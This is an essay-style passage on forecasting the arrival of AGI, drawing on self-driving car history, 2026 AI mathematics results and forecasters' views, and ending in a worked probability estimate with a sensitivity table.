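For a while the taxis made him seem too cautious. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to run a regular service in the center of a major city, San Francisco. Then one of its cars dragged a person another car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about it. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported that the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets because the cars caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency crews and sometimes injured people.

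In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his forecasts held up well and that he was, if anything, "a little too optimistic". At the start of 2026, he considered Waymo the clear leader and thought it had a real chance of success. He ranked Amazon's Zoox a distant second and did not count Tesla's service as a real one. He expected the whole self-driving effort in the United States to stop if both Waymo and Zoox failed.

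A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how much Waymo still depended on people. Traffic lights went out across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, and they passed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human. So many requests came at once that replies were delayed, and stopped cars blocked intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks's scorecard has a separate category for achievements that look automatic but rely on people the company does not mention.

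His record deserves respect, with some qualifications. Most of his dates for driverless cars are the earliest he thought something would happen, so they can be wrong only if it happens sooner. Fusion writers who gave only earliest dates were right too. He also grades his own forecasts, and in a later update he had already graded every one dated before 2030. Among the fast changes he missed was the growth in SpaceX's total Falcon 9 launches, which rose 38 percent a year, from 46 by 2018 to 582 by 2026. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might come soon, but it has not.

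### Is the lesson about ability or about deployment?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used self-driving cars to argue that a system can look as if it does everything long before it is reliable. This matters for AGI because errors accumulate over long jobs. If a job takes 100 steps and an AI gets each one right 99 percent of the time, with nobody correcting it, it finishes without an error about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. A demonstration looks nearly the same in both cases, but the improvement requires removing nine-tenths of the errors, and the remaining errors tend to involve rare situations.

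Many of the delays to self-driving cars came from waiting for cheaper sensors, for regulators and for arrangements to pick up passengers. Brooks deliberately forecast when there would be profitable businesses instead of when there would be demonstrations. Delays like these don't apply to AGI if the milestone is what AI can do, but they matter a great deal to someone forecasting when AI will do most of the world's work.

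The requests for human confirmation do reflect a limit in ability, because a driver who needs help with an unlit traffic signal has not fully learned to drive. AGI would have to handle the unusual cases in every occupation, so a defender of the comparison can argue that AGI will take longer than driving did. The comparison is weakest in its starting date, because we can't tell from the history of cars which year corresponds to AI in 2026. If it is 1987, reliable AGI is decades away, but if it is 2017, the wait could be much shorter.

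Errors are also less serious in most mental work than in driving. A car gets one chance at an intersection, while an AI that writes a faulty program can run it, see the error and try again. A 1 percent success rate would make a car useless, but a system with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a better than 99.99 percent chance of solving it within 1,000 attempts, provided it can recognize a correct solution.

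### The mathematics results of 2026

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where checking is easiest because a computer can verify every step of a proof. Earlier in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt was still discussing in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem. By the end of November, AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

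Sceptics who compare AI with fusion have to explain how researchers without a theory of intelligence built systems that could produce these proofs. Those who compare it with batteries can no longer say that announced leaps in AI never arrive. The proofs are also strong evidence against a general rule that hard problems need decades more work, because mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859.

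These mathematical results are weaker evidence about reliability. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 372 solutions and partial results, a success rate of about 9 percent. That is remarkable for open problems, but few employers would accept it for ordinary tasks. People also contributed, and Alpöge has described guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

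Patel quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, and that AI research may need them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value new concepts more than long lists of settled conjectures, while AI companies mostly want methods that make training cheaper or models better, and they can test those methods by experiment.

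A reader named Cindy Wu objected that someone first has to define "better" in a way that a model can't cheat, and that this is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that measures such as pretraining loss already exist, and suggests others, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. Useful measures do exist, but Kaplan's figures show that loss can stay almost constant while abilities improve, so a system that optimized loss would be working on only part of the problem.

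Patel thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and he does not claim that the proofs amount to AGI. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor.

### What forecasters now expect

Partly because of the mathematics results, Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. He argues that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that research will then speed up greatly because AI is doing it.

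Others expect it even sooner. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence strong enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027.

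Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, doubts the second step. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says a rapid takeoff requires AI to keep finding much better methods, over many rounds of improvement, with a fixed amount of computing power. He thinks there is too little evidence for this to give it more than a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. Even so, he expects AI to beat any game on Steam, an online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed within a year.

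Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Their disagreement sounds much larger when expressed as dates. They agree that even a 20 percent chance calls for serious plans.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, mostly dispute what happens after AGI arrives. They consider AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by what it can do. The slow spread of IPv6, electric motors and robotaxis supports this view. Their position is compatible with an early date for AGI, so a forecaster shouldn't count it as a prediction of a late one.

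### A worked estimate of AGI within ten years

The milestone for this estimate, taken from Davidson, is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. The deadline is the end of 2036. The milestone leaves out physical work and does not require anyone to adopt the software. AI has not met it yet, as the example of Patel's video editor shows.

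The starting probability is based on a first-trial probability of 1/100, with trials counted by growth in research effort. That gave 25 ÷ 299, or 8 percent, which is odds of 25 to 274. The adjustments below are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

The first adjustment is for what AI can already do. If AGI is coming by 2036, it would not be surprising to see AI solve famous open problems and write most of a company's code by 2026, so suppose the chance of that was 50 percent. If AGI is not coming by 2036, the starting model implies that it is probably more than a century away. Such early results would then be very surprising, so suppose their chance was 2.5 percent. The results are therefore 20 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036, which gives a factor of 20.

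AI also speeds up AI research, though people dispute by how much. This evidence overlaps with the first adjustment, so it gets a factor of only 2. The evidence in the other direction is AI's unreliability, its weakness on tasks that are hard to check and the long history of self-driving cars. Together these get a factor of 0.5. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon get no separate factor, because they rely mostly on the same results.

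The odds become (25 ÷ 274) × 20 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.8, or a probability of 65 percent. AI forecasts now depend partly on policy, much as fusion forecasts depended partly on government budgets, because senior people at both OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed shared limits on development. Allowing for a 10 percent chance that a deliberate, lasting slowdown keeps AGI from arriving in time lowers the probability to 58 percent.

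The table changes one choice at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Choice | Central value | Values tried | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 8% | 3% to 12% | 32% to 66% |
| Factor for what AI can already do | 20 | 5 to 60 | 28% to 76% |
| Factor for AI speeding up AI research | 2 | 1 to 3 | 43% to 66% |
| Factor for unreliability and narrow skills | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1 | 38% to 71% |
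| Chance of a lasting slowdown | 10% | 30% to 0% | 45% to 65% |

The factor for AI's present abilities changes the result most. Someone who thinks the 2026 results had a 10 percent chance of appearing, rather than 2.5 percent, if AGI doesn't arrive by 2036 would use a factor of 5 and get 28 percent. The choice of comparison technologies, which determines the starting probability, still changes the result by 34 percentage points. Using the most cautious value in every row gives 2 percent and using the most hopeful gives 96 percent, but few people would hold all the views in either set.

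Changing the definition of AGI can affect the estimate as much as any row in the table. If AGI must also do physical jobs, where progress has been slower, a further factor of 0.3 would lower the central estimate from 58 to 32 percent. Under the loosest definitions in use, AGI has already arrived.
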